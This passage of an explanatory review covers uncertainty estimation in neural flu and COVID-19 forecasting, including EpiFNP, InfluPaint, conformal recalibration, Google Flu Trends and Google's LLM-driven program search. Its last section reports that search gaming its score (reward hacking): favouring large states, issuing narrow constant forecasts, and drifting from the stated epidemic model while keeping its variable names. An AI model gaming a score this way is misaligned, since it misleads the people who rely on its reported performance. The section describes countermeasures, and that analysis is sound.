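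*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a method for new diseases with little or no past data, which compares the current outbreak with synthetic ones. For the first COVID-19 case counts in the four most populous states, its prediction intervals were relatively wide but often contained the actual counts. EpiFNP also compares the current outbreak with others, but it needs real ones.

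### EpiFNP: a range that depends on resemblance

Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues (2021) complain in *When in Doubt* that most epidemic models disregard uncertainty or aim only for an accurate central forecast. They call bootstrap sampling for neural forecasters "ad-hoc", although two of them had worked on DeepCOVID, which relied on it. They also have doubts about Bayesian networks, the approach of the University College London group, because a modeller has to choose a prior distribution for a huge number of individually meaningless weights. The simple priors usually chosen can understate uncertainty.

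Their alternative is a neural process. The idea comes from the Gaussian process, a statistical method that forecasts a new case from its resemblance to known cases and becomes less certain as that resemblance weakens. A neural process works similarly, but a network learns what counts as resemblance. The uncertainty comes from how the current season relates to past ones, and the network's weights stay fixed.

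Each forecast takes five steps:

1. A recurrent network reads the season's weekly ILI rates so far, and the same network reads every complete past season. It gives each season a summary, which is a short list of numbers. The summary draws on all the weeks, because the latest figures are often provisional.
2. Each number in the summary is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance, and the program draws a value from it. This allows for doubt about what kind of season it is.
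3. The program compares the current season's summary with that of each past season and turns the distance between them into a probability. It then links the current season to each past season at random, with that probability.
4. The linked seasons supply the mean and variance of a further set of random numbers. Another network combines these with a summary of all past seasons and with the current season's own summary, and gives the mean and variance of the forecast.
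5. The program repeats the process with fresh random draws and pools the results.

The probability in the third step is

$$p=\exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert u-u'\rVert^2\right)$$

where u and u′ are the two summaries and γ sets how quickly the probability falls as they move apart. Identical seasons have a probability of 1 and very different ones a probability close to 0.

Suppose there are three past seasons and the current one closely resembles the first, with link probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05. The chance that a draw links to none of them is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 6%. Most draws therefore use the first season and give similar forecasts. If the current season is instead unlike any of them, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, about 81% of draws link to no past season. In those draws, the random numbers in the fourth step come from a standard normal distribution, which carries no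 information about past seasons. These numbers vary a lot from draw to draw, so the forecasts spread out.

The links also show which past seasons a forecast relies on. Late in the 2015–16 season, for example, the model linked mostly to the 2005, 2006 and 2010 seasons, whose curves had a similar shape. Around peaks, the link probabilities fell and the ranges widened. Kamarthi and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time and found that the random links mattered most for the range.

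### EpiFNP against its rivals

The test covered the national ILI rate over the six seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20. The model trained once at the start of each season, using only data from earlier seasons, and training took about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical error of the central forecast. The calibration score is the average gap between each confidence level, from 0 to 100%, and the actual coverage at that level. A model whose coverage was always ten points short would score 0.10. Lower is better for both measures.

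| Model | RMSE, 2 weeks ahead | RMSE, 4 weeks ahead | Calibration score, 2 weeks | Calibration score, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiFNP | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Delta density (statistical) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Recurrent neural process | 0.61 | 1.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| EpiDeep (neural) | 0.73 | 1.81 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Empirical Bayes (statistical) | 1.21 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
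| Gaussian process | 1.28 | 1.45 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Bayesian neural network | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Neural network with dropout | 2.24 | 2.61 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

EpiFNP had the smallest error and the best calibration, but its lead varied with how far ahead it was forecasting. Kamarthi and colleagues say that it is up to 2.4 times better calibrated than its rivals, a figure that comes from forecasts four weeks ahead. At two and three weeks, Empirical Bayes, an older statistical method that has won forecasting competitions, was almost as well calibrated (0.082 against 0.081 at three weeks). The central forecasts from Empirical Bayes were much worse, however, so its ranges were well calibrated but wide. Three weeks ahead, delta density matched EpiFNP's RMSE of 0.79.

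The recurrent neural process, an earlier relative of EpiFNP, had the third-smallest RMSE at two weeks but very poor calibration, so using a neural process does not guarantee a reliable uncertainty range. The Bayesian network did surprisingly badly, worse than a standard seasonal ARIMA model two and four weeks ahead. That may reflect how carefully each competing model was set up as much as how good the methods are, so this result is not enough to dismiss Bayesian networks.

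A second test depended more on the accuracy of the ranges. Each model forecast one week ahead, then used samples from that forecast as input for the next week, so a bad range at the start would affect every later forecast. Four weeks ahead, the Bayesian network's RMSE rose to 4.78 and its calibration score to 0.42. EpiFNP's were 0.99 and 0.048, close to its results when it forecast the fourth week directly.

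In the 2019–20 season, COVID-19 patients with flu-like symptoms pushed the ILI rate to a third peak, a pattern that no earlier season in the data had shown. EpiFNP's RMSE three weeks ahead was 18% lower than the best rival's, and it was the only model whose 95% interval contained the whole curve. Its design is meant to produce intervals that cover unfamiliar outcomes like this one, and the COVID-19 Hub's forecasts often lacked such coverage.

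This result covers only one season, and the test was retrospective, although Kamarthi and colleagues describe the setting as real-time because the model was trained only on earlier seasons. The widened range may also not be wide enough. When no past season resembles the current one, the width depends on how the final network handles input that was rare in training. The method also needs past seasons for comparison. EpiFNP had data going back to 2003, whereas DeepCOVID had nothing comparable in April 2020.

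### Ranges from an epidemic model

The alternative to a library of past seasons is to build in some theory about how diseases spread. *DeepGLEAM* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) starts from a mechanistic simulation called GLEAM and trains a network to correct its errors. DeepGLEAM forecast deaths for the Hub, so its live scores can be compared with those of MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, an entry from the laboratory behind GLEAM. Their central forecasts had the same average error, 0.78 relative to the baseline. DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes, against 71% for the simulation. But its 50% intervals contained 70%, so they were much too wide, and its relative WIS was worse, at 0.83 against 0.77. The comparison is rough because the entries did not cover all the same weeks, but DeepGLEAM seems to have given more cautious ranges without forecasting better overall.

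Gaskin, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Neural parameter calibration and uncertainty quantification for epidemic forecasting*, use a network differently, to fit the parameters of an epidemic model, such as the rate of infection, and give a probability distribution for each. Running the model with many parameter values then produces a range of forecasts. If people recover at a rate of 0.25 a day, for example, an infection rate of 0.30 a day makes an outbreak grow by about 5% a day at the start, and 0.32 makes it grow by about 7%. After four weeks, 100 infections become about 400 in the first case and 700 in the second. A small uncertainty in one parameter therefore produces a wide range of forecasts, and the range widens the further ahead the forecast goes, without any further adjustment.

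Such distributions are usually found with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which tries many parameter values and keeps them in proportion to how well they explain the data. On COVID-19 data from Berlin in 2020, the neural method fitted and predicted more accurately than MCMC and took minutes instead of hours. On a simpler epidemic model, it also converged to the correct distribution. The speed would help an agency that has to update its forecasts every week. But the COVID-19 test covered only one city in the pandemic's first year, and a range of this kind can include only outcomes that the epidemic model allows.

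A physics-informed neural network puts the equations into the training instead. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting*, applied one to COVID-19 in California. The network takes the date as input and outputs the size of nine groups, such as susceptible, infectious and hospitalised people. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{ODE}}$$

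The first term is the error on the observed data, which cover cases, admissions, deaths, mobility and vaccination. The second measures how far the output departs from the epidemic model's equations, so it penalizes a network that fits the counts but describes an impossible epidemic. One of these equations is dS/dt = −βSI/N, which means that susceptible people (S) become infected at a rate that depends on the number of infectious people (I), the population (N) and the transmission rate (β).

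The equations improved the network's forecasts. For hospital admissions, the physics-informed network's WIS was 0.57 times that of a naive forecast one week ahead and 0.79 times four weeks ahead, compared with 0.68 and 1.22 for the same kind of network without the equations. For cases, a conventional statistical fit of the same epidemic model did better than the physics-informed network at every horizon.

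The ranges are the weak part. Qian and colleagues put a normal distribution around each central forecast and based its spread on the errors of 70 forecasts at that horizon, the same forecasts they then scored. A forecaster in November 2020 could not have known how large the errors of 2021 would be, so the WIS figures make the model look better than it was. The spread is also the same in a lull as in a surge, and the paper doesn't report how often the true values fell within the ranges. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no built-in way to quantify its uncertainty when the input data are noisy. Its estimate of the transmission rate also did not follow the reference figures until they supplied a few of those figures during training.

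Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, derive the forecast range from the epidemic's parameters. They trained a small network once on simulated epidemics with 1,068 combinations of infection and recovery rates, so it does not need retraining when new data arrive. Each week, they use MCMC with the network to find the rates and timing that best explain the last five weeks of Italian influenza-like illness (ILI) data, then draw 1,000 samples from the result to get the forecast range.

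In retrospective tests on national data, it beat a simple baseline in both seasons tested, with a WIS of 1.63 against 1.90 in 2023–24 and 1.36 against 1.71 in 2024–25. Compared with the models that forecast the 2023–24 season live for Italy's forecasting hub, it had a relative WIS of 0.98, while the hub's ensemble had 0.57.

The flu forecaster's ranges were far too narrow, as Rama and colleagues acknowledge. Its 90% intervals contained 39% of outcomes in 2023–24 and 58% in 2024–25. One likely cause is that they assume too little noise in the data. They convert the ILI rate to cases in a population of a million and treat these as a random count, so 10 cases per 1,000 patients becomes 10,000 cases with a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. Doctors' weekly reports are surely noisier than that, and a model that assumes so little noise will underestimate the uncertainty in the rates it infers.

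## InfluPaint, an accurate but overconfident neural flu forecast

InfluPaint, a neural network, has been forecasting in FluSight since 2022, so its uncertainty ranges have been tested in real time. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), two epidemiologists at the University of North Carolina, describe it in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. In 2024–25 its central forecasts had the smallest average error of the 36 models they ranked, but its 90% intervals missed nearly half of the outcomes.

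### A flu season as an image

InfluPaint represents a flu season as a 52-by-51-pixel image, with the weeks of the season on one axis and the 50 states and Washington D.C. on the other. The brightness of each pixel represents the number of flu admissions in that place and week. This format let Lemaitre and Lessler use a diffusion model, the type of network behind GenCast's weather forecasts.

They set the brightness with a square root, z = 2√(x/M), where x is the number of admissions and M is the largest number in the dataset. If M is 10,000, a week with 100 admissions gets a brightness of 0.2. A proportional scale would give it 0.02, and small states would be barely visible next to Texas. The square root noticeably improved the forecasts.

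To train the network, a program picks a season from the training set and mixes it with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here x₀ is the season, ε is the noise, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 at step 1 to almost 0 at step 500, when almost only noise is left. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. If a pixel has a brightness of 1.2, the noise there is −0.5 and ᾱ is 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −0.5, the program can recover the original 1.2. The network cannot estimate the noise from one pixel alone, but it learns to recognise the underlying epidemic curve from the surrounding weeks and the other states.

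To create a new season, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, as GenCast does. The 512 seasons that Lemaitre and Lessler generated this way included early, late and double peaks. Flu activity in different states rose and fell together less than it does in reality, with an average correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.83 in the two most recent seasons.

### Filling in the missing weeks

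Halfway through a winter, the picture is half finished. The weeks so far are known and the rest are blank. Image editors fill blanks with a technique called inpainting, and InfluPaint's first live version used an inpainting algorithm called RePaint, which works as follows:

1. The program fills the whole picture with noise.
2. It overwrites the known weeks with the real counts, after adding as much noise to them as the rest of the picture has at that step.
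3. The network estimates the noise across the whole picture, and the program removes some of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no noise is left. The known weeks then match the real counts, and the network has filled in the others to go with them.

RePaint tended to leave a visible jump between the last real week and the first forecast week, which worsened the calibration of the 2022–23 forecasts. Lemaitre and Lessler later switched to CoPaint, which adjusts the known and unknown weeks together at every step and makes the transition much smoother.

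The network trains only on removing noise from complete seasons, not on forecasting. It can therefore fill any gap in the data without retraining, such as missing reports from a state. It still produced plausible curves when the researchers hid half of the states. It did worse when a state behaved unlike its neighbours. Given only the later weeks of Florida's 2023–24 season, it underestimated the exceptionally high early weeks.

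For each forecast, InfluPaint fills in the picture 512 times from different noise, which takes 20 to 40 minutes on a high-end graphics card. This gives 512 possible values for, for example, Ohio's admissions in two weeks' time. The 26th lowest is roughly the 5% quantile and the 26th highest roughly the 95% quantile, and the program calculates all 23 FluSight quantiles this way. Each sample is a complete season, so the samples can also represent two quite different futures. In the forecast from 2 December 2023, admissions rose over the next three weeks in some samples and fell in others.

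### Twenty real seasons and 1,240 simulated ones

Image generators need many training images, but there are few flu seasons to make them from. Shemetov and Weber (2025), who forecast for Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, write in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* that the hospital admissions data start in 2020 and that the pandemic made the first two seasons abnormal, which left effectively two seasons to learn from. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* cites the same shortage as a reason very large machine-learning models are hard to apply to these diseases, and adds that training them on more general data has had limited success.

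Lemaitre and Lessler took 20 real seasons from older measures. Thirteen are from ILI rates and seven from admissions to a network of selected hospitals, which they scaled by population to cover every state. Some of these are probably the same winters measured twice, so the neural network may have trained on fewer than 20 different winters. They added 1,240 simulated seasons from mechanistic models, most of them from the Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, where several teams project whole seasons under different assumptions.

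They tested four mixtures of the two sources and added up the WIS of the resulting forecasts over 2023–24 and 2024–25. Lower is better.

| Training data | Different seasons | Total WIS | Compared with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 1,260 | 647,816 | – |
| 70% real, 30% simulated | 1,260 | 704,939 | 8.8% worse |
| Real only | 20 | 707,704 | 9.2% worse |
| Simulated only | 1,240 | 724,125 | 11.8% worse |

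The percentages in the first column come from repeating the real seasons. In the best mixture, which has 3,000 pictures, each real season appears about 45 times. With 70% real data, each appears about 105 times. The extra copies add no information and leave less room for simulations.

Simulated seasons alone did worst, although there were 62 times as many of them. Lemaitre and Lessler say this raises doubts about how good and how varied the simulations are. The real seasons may have taught the network what flu looks like while the simulations added variety, but each row is a single trained model, so the gap between the second and third rows means little. Lemaitre and Lessler also tried to create variety by adding random noise to the counts, shifting seasons by a few weeks and changing their height, but this generally made the forecasts worse.

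InfluPaint therefore depends more on mechanistic modelling than its description as "purely" deep learning suggests. In the best mixture, 70% of its training data comes from mechanistic models. Neural weather models similarly learn from a reconstruction of past weather that a physics model helped to make.

### The live record

The table shows how InfluPaint's FluSight submissions performed each season, and how its final version performed when Lemaitre and Lessler later ran it on the same seasons.

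| Season | Test | Rank by WIS | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Live | 9th of 17 | 1.05 | 36% | – |
| 2023–24 | Live | 24th of 27 | 1.10 | 28.7% | 71.7% |
| 2024–25 | Live | 1st of 36 | 0.71 | 14.8% | 52.6% |
| 2023–24 | Retrospective | 5th of 33 | – | 48% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | Retrospective | 8th of 43 | – | 51% | 85% |

The relative WIS for 2022–23 comes from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, which reports slightly better coverage for the 50% intervals, at 40%, and 75% coverage for the 95% intervals.

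Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, InfluPaint rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, but its coverage got much worse. Its 50% intervals contained only 15% of outcomes in 2024–25, so Lemaitre and Lessler understate the problem when their summary calls that season's forecasts "somewhat overconfident". If the errors were normally distributed, the 90% intervals would have needed to be about 2.3 times as wide to reach their stated coverage, and the 50% intervals about 3.6 times as wide.

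The season was difficult, with several peaks, but that does not explain the shortfall. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, found that the 95% intervals of CDC's ensemble contained 91% of state outcomes that winter. However, Delphi's *season summary 2025* found that most teams' 90% intervals were too narrow, so InfluPaint was an extreme case of a common problem.

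InfluPaint was still part of the challenge at the end of May, when CDC (2026) plotted its forecasts with those of 28 other models. This is adoption only in the weaker sense of being one contribution among many.

### How an overconfident model can come first

As with the MOBS model in 2022–23, a median that is usually close can offset the WIS penalty for overconfident ranges. Assuming normally distributed errors, the table shows the expected CRPS, which the WIS approximates, for three forecasters.

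| Forecaster | Actual standard deviation of the errors | Standard deviation the forecast states | Coverage of 90% intervals | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 100 | 100 | 90% | 56.4 |
| Overconfident | 100 | 40 | 49% | 63.4 |
| Overconfident, with a better median | 85 | 34 | 49% | 53.9 |

Stating less than half the true uncertainty makes the score only 12% worse. A median 15% closer to the true value more than offsets this, so the third forecaster scores better than the first even though its 90% intervals miss the true value half the time.

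InfluPaint's own scores are consistent with this. In 2024–25 its WIS was 97.9. Without prediction intervals it would have been 128.3, the average error of its median, so the intervals improved its score by 24%. Flusion's intervals improved its score by 35% the year before. InfluPaint's intervals still helped, but most of its success came from the median.

If the misses fell equally above and below the intervals, admissions exceeded InfluPaint's 95% quantile about one time in four, instead of the expected one in twenty. A hospital that set its bed numbers by that quantile would have run short about five times as often as planned.

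### First on one score and eleventh on another

In 2024–25 InfluPaint ranked first on absolute WIS and eleventh on relative WIS. Absolute WIS is a plain average, so a model that skips difficult weeks gets a better score. Relative WIS uses pairwise comparisons, which remove most of that advantage.

In 2022–23, InfluPaint submitted 76% of the possible forecasts. Its average WIS was 61.1 against the baseline's 67.7, which looks 10% better, but its relative WIS of 1.05 means it was 5% worse. The forecasts it skipped were probably harder than average. On relative WIS it would have ranked 14th of those 17 entries, counting the baseline and leaving out CDC's ensemble. The 2024–25 ranking included any model that had submitted at least 70% of its forecasts, so the same thing may have happened again.

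The two rankings can also differ because they weight large states differently. Suppose the baseline's WIS is 400 in Texas and 4 in Wyoming, and a model scores 300 and 6. On a plain average the model is 24% better than the baseline, because the Texas scores are so much larger. But the ratios are 0.75 and 1.5, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.06, so with equal weights the model is 6% worse. CDC uses the geometric mean in its evaluations and leaves out national forecasts because their numbers are so much bigger. It isn't clear which of the two effects explains InfluPaint's ten-place drop.

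The first-place ranking is uncertain for other reasons too. Delphi scored a different set of forecasts for the same season and ranked a model called PSI-PROF first. It also warns that a few large misses can change the ranking because each model's scores vary so much, with a standard deviation often larger than the average.

### Good ranges in the test, poor ranges live

In a retrospective test on the same two winters, the 90% intervals from InfluPaint's final version contained 85% of outcomes in each winter, compared with 72% and 53% for the live forecasts. The retrospective and live tests differed in at least three ways, and Lemaitre and Lessler did not measure the effect of each separately.

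The retrospective test used final, corrected counts up to each forecast date, while the live forecasts used the first reports. InfluPaint treats the latest counts as exact and makes every sample pass close to them. If a state reports 400 admissions and later corrects this to 460, all 512 samples start from a count that is too low, and their spread doesn't account for the error. Delphi found that one of its own models scored about 20% better with corrected data in 2024–25, mostly during the rise and the peak. The model's coverage also improved.

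The software also changed. The live forecasts came from earlier versions, with different training data and different inpainting.

The third difference is hindsight. Lemaitre and Lessler kept the two test seasons out of the training data, but they chose the final version by comparing candidates on those seasons, which tends to make the chosen version look more accurate than it is. The training set also included simulations made for 2024–25 by modelling teams who could have known how 2023–24 turned out, so the test on 2023–24 may not have been completely blind.

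The 85% is therefore better treated as a best case. Lemaitre and Lessler acknowledge that their comparison with live models is biased in InfluPaint's favour. Much of the evidence for neural disease forecasts has the same problem, since the calibration figures for the Bayesian networks and EpiFNP also come from past data. A stricter test would run one fixed version of InfluPaint on the counts that were available each Wednesday. Delphi keeps dated copies of those counts, so the data for this test exist.

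### What the researchers propose

Lemaitre and Lessler present InfluPaint as a proof of concept. They write that it did not outperform many existing methods, some of which draw on decades of epidemiological expertise, but that a deep-learning model can compete in real time. They list its weaknesses as biased training data, no allowance for late reports, heavy computing requirements and forecasts that nobody can explain in terms of transmission.

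InfluPaint's developers mainly suggest training the network directly on forecasting and adding a nowcasting step. Nowcasting would address the corrected-data problem, since uncertainty about last week would widen the range for next week. Training on forecasting would remove some of the flexibility that lets InfluPaint fill any gap. They also suggest adding climate, mobility or virus data, and using a diffusion model to learn the errors of a mechanistic model.

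### Recalibrating on recent errors

Another approach is to keep the model unchanged and adjust its forecast ranges based on its past performance. Lemaitre and Lessler do not propose this, but InfluPaint is an obvious candidate because its ranges have been too narrow in every season.

The simplest form is conformal prediction. A forecaster collects, say, 99 past errors and sorts them by size. If the 90th smallest is 120 admissions, the 90% interval for the next forecast is the central estimate plus or minus 120. With any model, this interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, provided the new error is as likely as any past one to be large. Epidemics break that condition because errors grow during a surge.

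Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, build on newer methods that drop the condition and correct the forecast after every outcome. The program adds an offset θ to each quantile and updates it each week:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(\mathrm{cov}_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the quantile's level, cov is 1 if the outcome was at or below the quantile and 0 if it was above, and η sets the step size. For the 95% quantile with η at 20 admissions, the quantile rises by 19 after each week when the outcome exceeds it and falls by 1 after each week when the outcome doesn't. The increases and decreases cancel when outcomes exceed the quantile one week in twenty.

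Applying this to each quantile separately can put them out of order, so that the 60% quantile is below the 50% one. This happened with COVID-19 forecasts in 87% of weeks on average. Ding and colleagues solve it by keeping a hidden set of offsets that may go out of order and publishing the closest ordered set of quantiles. They then update the hidden offsets according to whether the published quantiles covered the outcome.

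They tested the method on 15 teams' forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 states, with each series covering 68 to 152 weeks. Calibration improved for every team at every horizon from one to four weeks, and became almost perfect for most teams. The quantile loss, which is equivalent to the WIS, stayed about the same or improved slightly. The method can also start from a point forecast by setting all the quantiles to the same number and letting the offsets spread them out.

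The guarantee has limits that matter for flu. It requires the model's errors to stay within some bound, and it covers only the long-run average, so the intervals could still fail at every peak if they were too wide in quiet weeks. It is also weak over short periods. For a single quantile, if errors never exceed 1,000 admissions and η is 100, the gap between stated and actual coverage is guaranteed to be at most 11 divided by the number of weeks. That is about 7 percentage points after 152 weeks but 41 after the 27 weeks of a FluSight season, which is too loose to be useful, although in practice the method usually does much better than its worst case. Feedback also comes later for longer forecasts, since a four-week forecast can't be checked for four weeks. And a team that changes its model every summer, as InfluPaint's did, would be correcting the new model's errors with offsets learned from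 the old one.

*Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, one of two July 2026 papers that apply related methods to epidemics, estimates how many people each infected person goes on to infect. This measures current spread and is not a forecast. On simulated flu data, the usual 95% range contained the true value 51% of the time. Across six levels from 50% to 95%, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 42 percentage points for the usual range and 4 for a conformal range. On real flu data, where the true value is unknown, the gaps were 27 and 4 points when measured against estimates made at the end of the season.

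*TREA-Net* (2026) forecasts dengue up to eight weeks ahead by correcting TiRex, a general-purpose forecaster, and bases its 90% intervals on recent errors. In four examples from Malaysia and Mexico, the intervals contained nearly all the later observations and were fairly narrow in the two places where TiRex was already accurate.

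## Google's two flu systems

In the season after InfluPaint's first place, Google came first in FluSight with programs that a language model had written. Google's earlier flu system, Google Flu Trends, ran from 2008 to 2015 and is probably the best-known failure in the field. It published one number a week with no range, but it is not good evidence that missing uncertainty estimates put health agencies off neural network forecasts, because it was not a neural network and a range would not have prevented its failure.

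### The tracker that overestimated flu

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the ILI rate before CDC published it. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), a group of Google staff and a CDC epidemiologist, explain the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common US search queries, tested how well each one tracked past ILI rates, and added the best 45 together. A regression turned that total into an estimate:

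$$\mathrm{logit}(I)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(Q)+\varepsilon$$

Here I is the ILI rate, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If β₁ is 1 and the share of flu searches doubles, the estimate roughly doubles too, for example from 3% to 5.8%, whatever caused the searches.

The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures in a season that the group had held back for testing. They then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google changed the queries. In the winter of 2012–13 the estimates were too high, at about double CDC's figures around the peak.

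In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) showed that Flu Trends had begun overestimating flu before the 2012–13 season. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They gave two main reasons. The first was overfitting. With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by accident or because they also peak in winter, such as the searches about high school basketball that the original team had removed by hand. The second was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could produce more flu searches without more flu. Google attributed the errors to heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which could explain one bad winter but hardly two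 years of high estimates.

Flu Trends' past errors had been small, so an uncertainty range based on them would have been narrow, and the 2012–13 figures would have fallen far outside it. Using the data CDC already had would have helped more. Lazer and colleagues found that Flu Trends had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from CDC's delayed figures and 0.23 for the two combined. Google added CDC data to the model in 2014. It stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and offered its search data to CDC and some university groups instead.

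CDC's actions don't show that Flu Trends' overestimate taught health officials to avoid opaque models. In November 2013, nine months after the overestimate made the news, the agency announced its first flu forecasting challenge and asked entrants to use digital data such as web searches and Twitter posts. Some officials may have become warier in private, but it would take interviews or surveys to establish that. The common belief that Flu Trends made officials distrust later models rests mostly on its plausibility.

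### Programs that write forecasting programs

Google's second system is called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), and forecasting is only one of its uses. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, also applied it to genetics, satellite images and the brain activity of zebrafish. It works on any task where a computer can score the answer:

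1. A researcher supplies a description of the task, the data and a scoring rule. The researcher can add an idea to follow, such as a summary of a published method.
2. A language model writes a program in Python. The system runs the program on past data and scores the result.
3. A search procedure picks one of the programs written so far, and the language model rewrites it with the code and the score in view.
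4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. The best score usually stops improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

The third step is a tree search, in which every program is a branch that the system can return to. Always rewriting the best program would get stuck, so the search picks the program u with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{RankScore}(u)+\frac{c}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

The rank score runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. |T| is the number of programs so far, and V(u) counts the program and all its descendants. N is the sum of V over all the programs, and c is a constant, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose the first program has been rewritten eight times, making nine programs in total, and every rewrite did worse. The first program's value is 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. The second-best program has no descendants, so its value is 0.875 + 0.23 = 1.10, and the language model rewrites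 that one next.

On a flu forecasting task, Aygün and colleagues compared a search through 128 programs with the best of 1,000 separate attempts. The search gave a lower WIS with all five language models they tried, but the size of the gain varied. It was 21% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and under 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is within the normal variation between runs. These scores come from the data that the search was optimising on, so they are evidence that it improves the score efficiently, but not that its forecasts will be accurate on later data.

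Many of the ideas ERA used came from other forecasters. Aygün and colleagues gave it short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and its versions scored better than the originals in six cases. The other two originals used outside data that ERA lacked. The researchers then had ERA create 26 hybrids, each combining two existing models, and 11 scored better than both of the models they combined. One successful hybrid combined an epidemiological model, which estimates how many people each infected person infects, with a statistical model that follows recent trends.

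### A good result on past data

The group's main forecasting test covered COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25. For each period, ERA searched for the program that did best on the previous six weeks and used it to forecast. Its average WIS over the season was 26, about 10% better than the Hub ensemble's 29.

The paper's summary instead highlights 14 models that beat the ensemble, which is weaker evidence because the count comes from forecasts made on only three dates. A referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* (2026), which *Nature* published with the final paper, that the ensemble had outperformed the season's winning model over this short period.

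The test also used the 1 May 2025 version of the data, so the programs could learn from counts that hospitals had since corrected. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a blog post by a University of Virginia forecaster who had submitted to the Hub, raises this problem. The forecaster had seen many models do well on past data but fail in real time, when reports arrive late or not at all. The post called for a live test before calling the result a breakthrough, and Google started one two months later.

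### How a search can game its score

A search that tries hundreds of programs will exploit any weakness in the score, raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking.

Searching many programs can turn up one that scored well only by chance. If 1,000 programs are equally good and their scores on six weeks of data differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will score about 6.5 points above average, and none of that advantage will last. Flu Trends had the same problem because it selected from 50 million queries.

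*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) describes a related fault in another automated search, which looked for programs to forecast ILI rates in the United States and its ten health regions. The system had to fit each program's parameters before scoring it. When the fitting stopped too early, the scores did not reliably show how well the programs would forecast, and the search overfitted to the scores.

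The referee who raised the question of the three weeks also noted that, at some stages of COVID-19, a forecaster can greatly improve its score by predicting a low constant number with a narrow range. If a state has about five admissions every week, an interval of 4 to 6 incurs almost no penalty for width and rarely misses. A program that had learned only this would score well until the next wave. Aygün and colleagues responded with plots of actual forecasts, and the referee concluded that the clearest advantage of ERA's forecasts was their narrower ranges, which still usually contained the outcome. Good ranges should do this, but the plots covered only a few places and dates.

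The team changed the score for the live forecasts. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the system on past data and found that a log-scale score prevented reward hacking. To see why raw counts are easier to exploit, suppose that 1,000 people go into hospital in a large state and 10 in a small one.

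| Program | Forecast for large state | Forecast for small state | Total error, raw counts | Total error, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 950 | 20 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Q | 900 | 11 | 101 | 0.20 |

P scores better on raw counts, although its forecast for the small state is double the truth. A search that optimises the score on raw counts can therefore keep improving by tuning its programs to a few big states and ignoring the rest. Scoring on logarithms prevents this, but it gives small states as much weight as large ones, even though the small states' counts are mostly noise. The public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards also use WIS on logarithms, so some of the benefit may simply come from optimising the same measure that the leaderboards use.

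Martinson and colleagues also added an automated judge, which checks whether a program follows the scientific theory it is supposed to implement. For example, the renewal equation, a standard description of an epidemic, sets new infections equal to a reproduction number R times a weighted sum of recent infections. If the last three weeks had 100, 80 and 60 infections, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 90, and an R of 1.2 gives 108 new infections. A language model told to use this equation could drift away from it over many rewrites, keeping the variable called R but forecasting from a plain trend line because the trend line scores better. The score can't reveal this change because it depends only on the forecasts.

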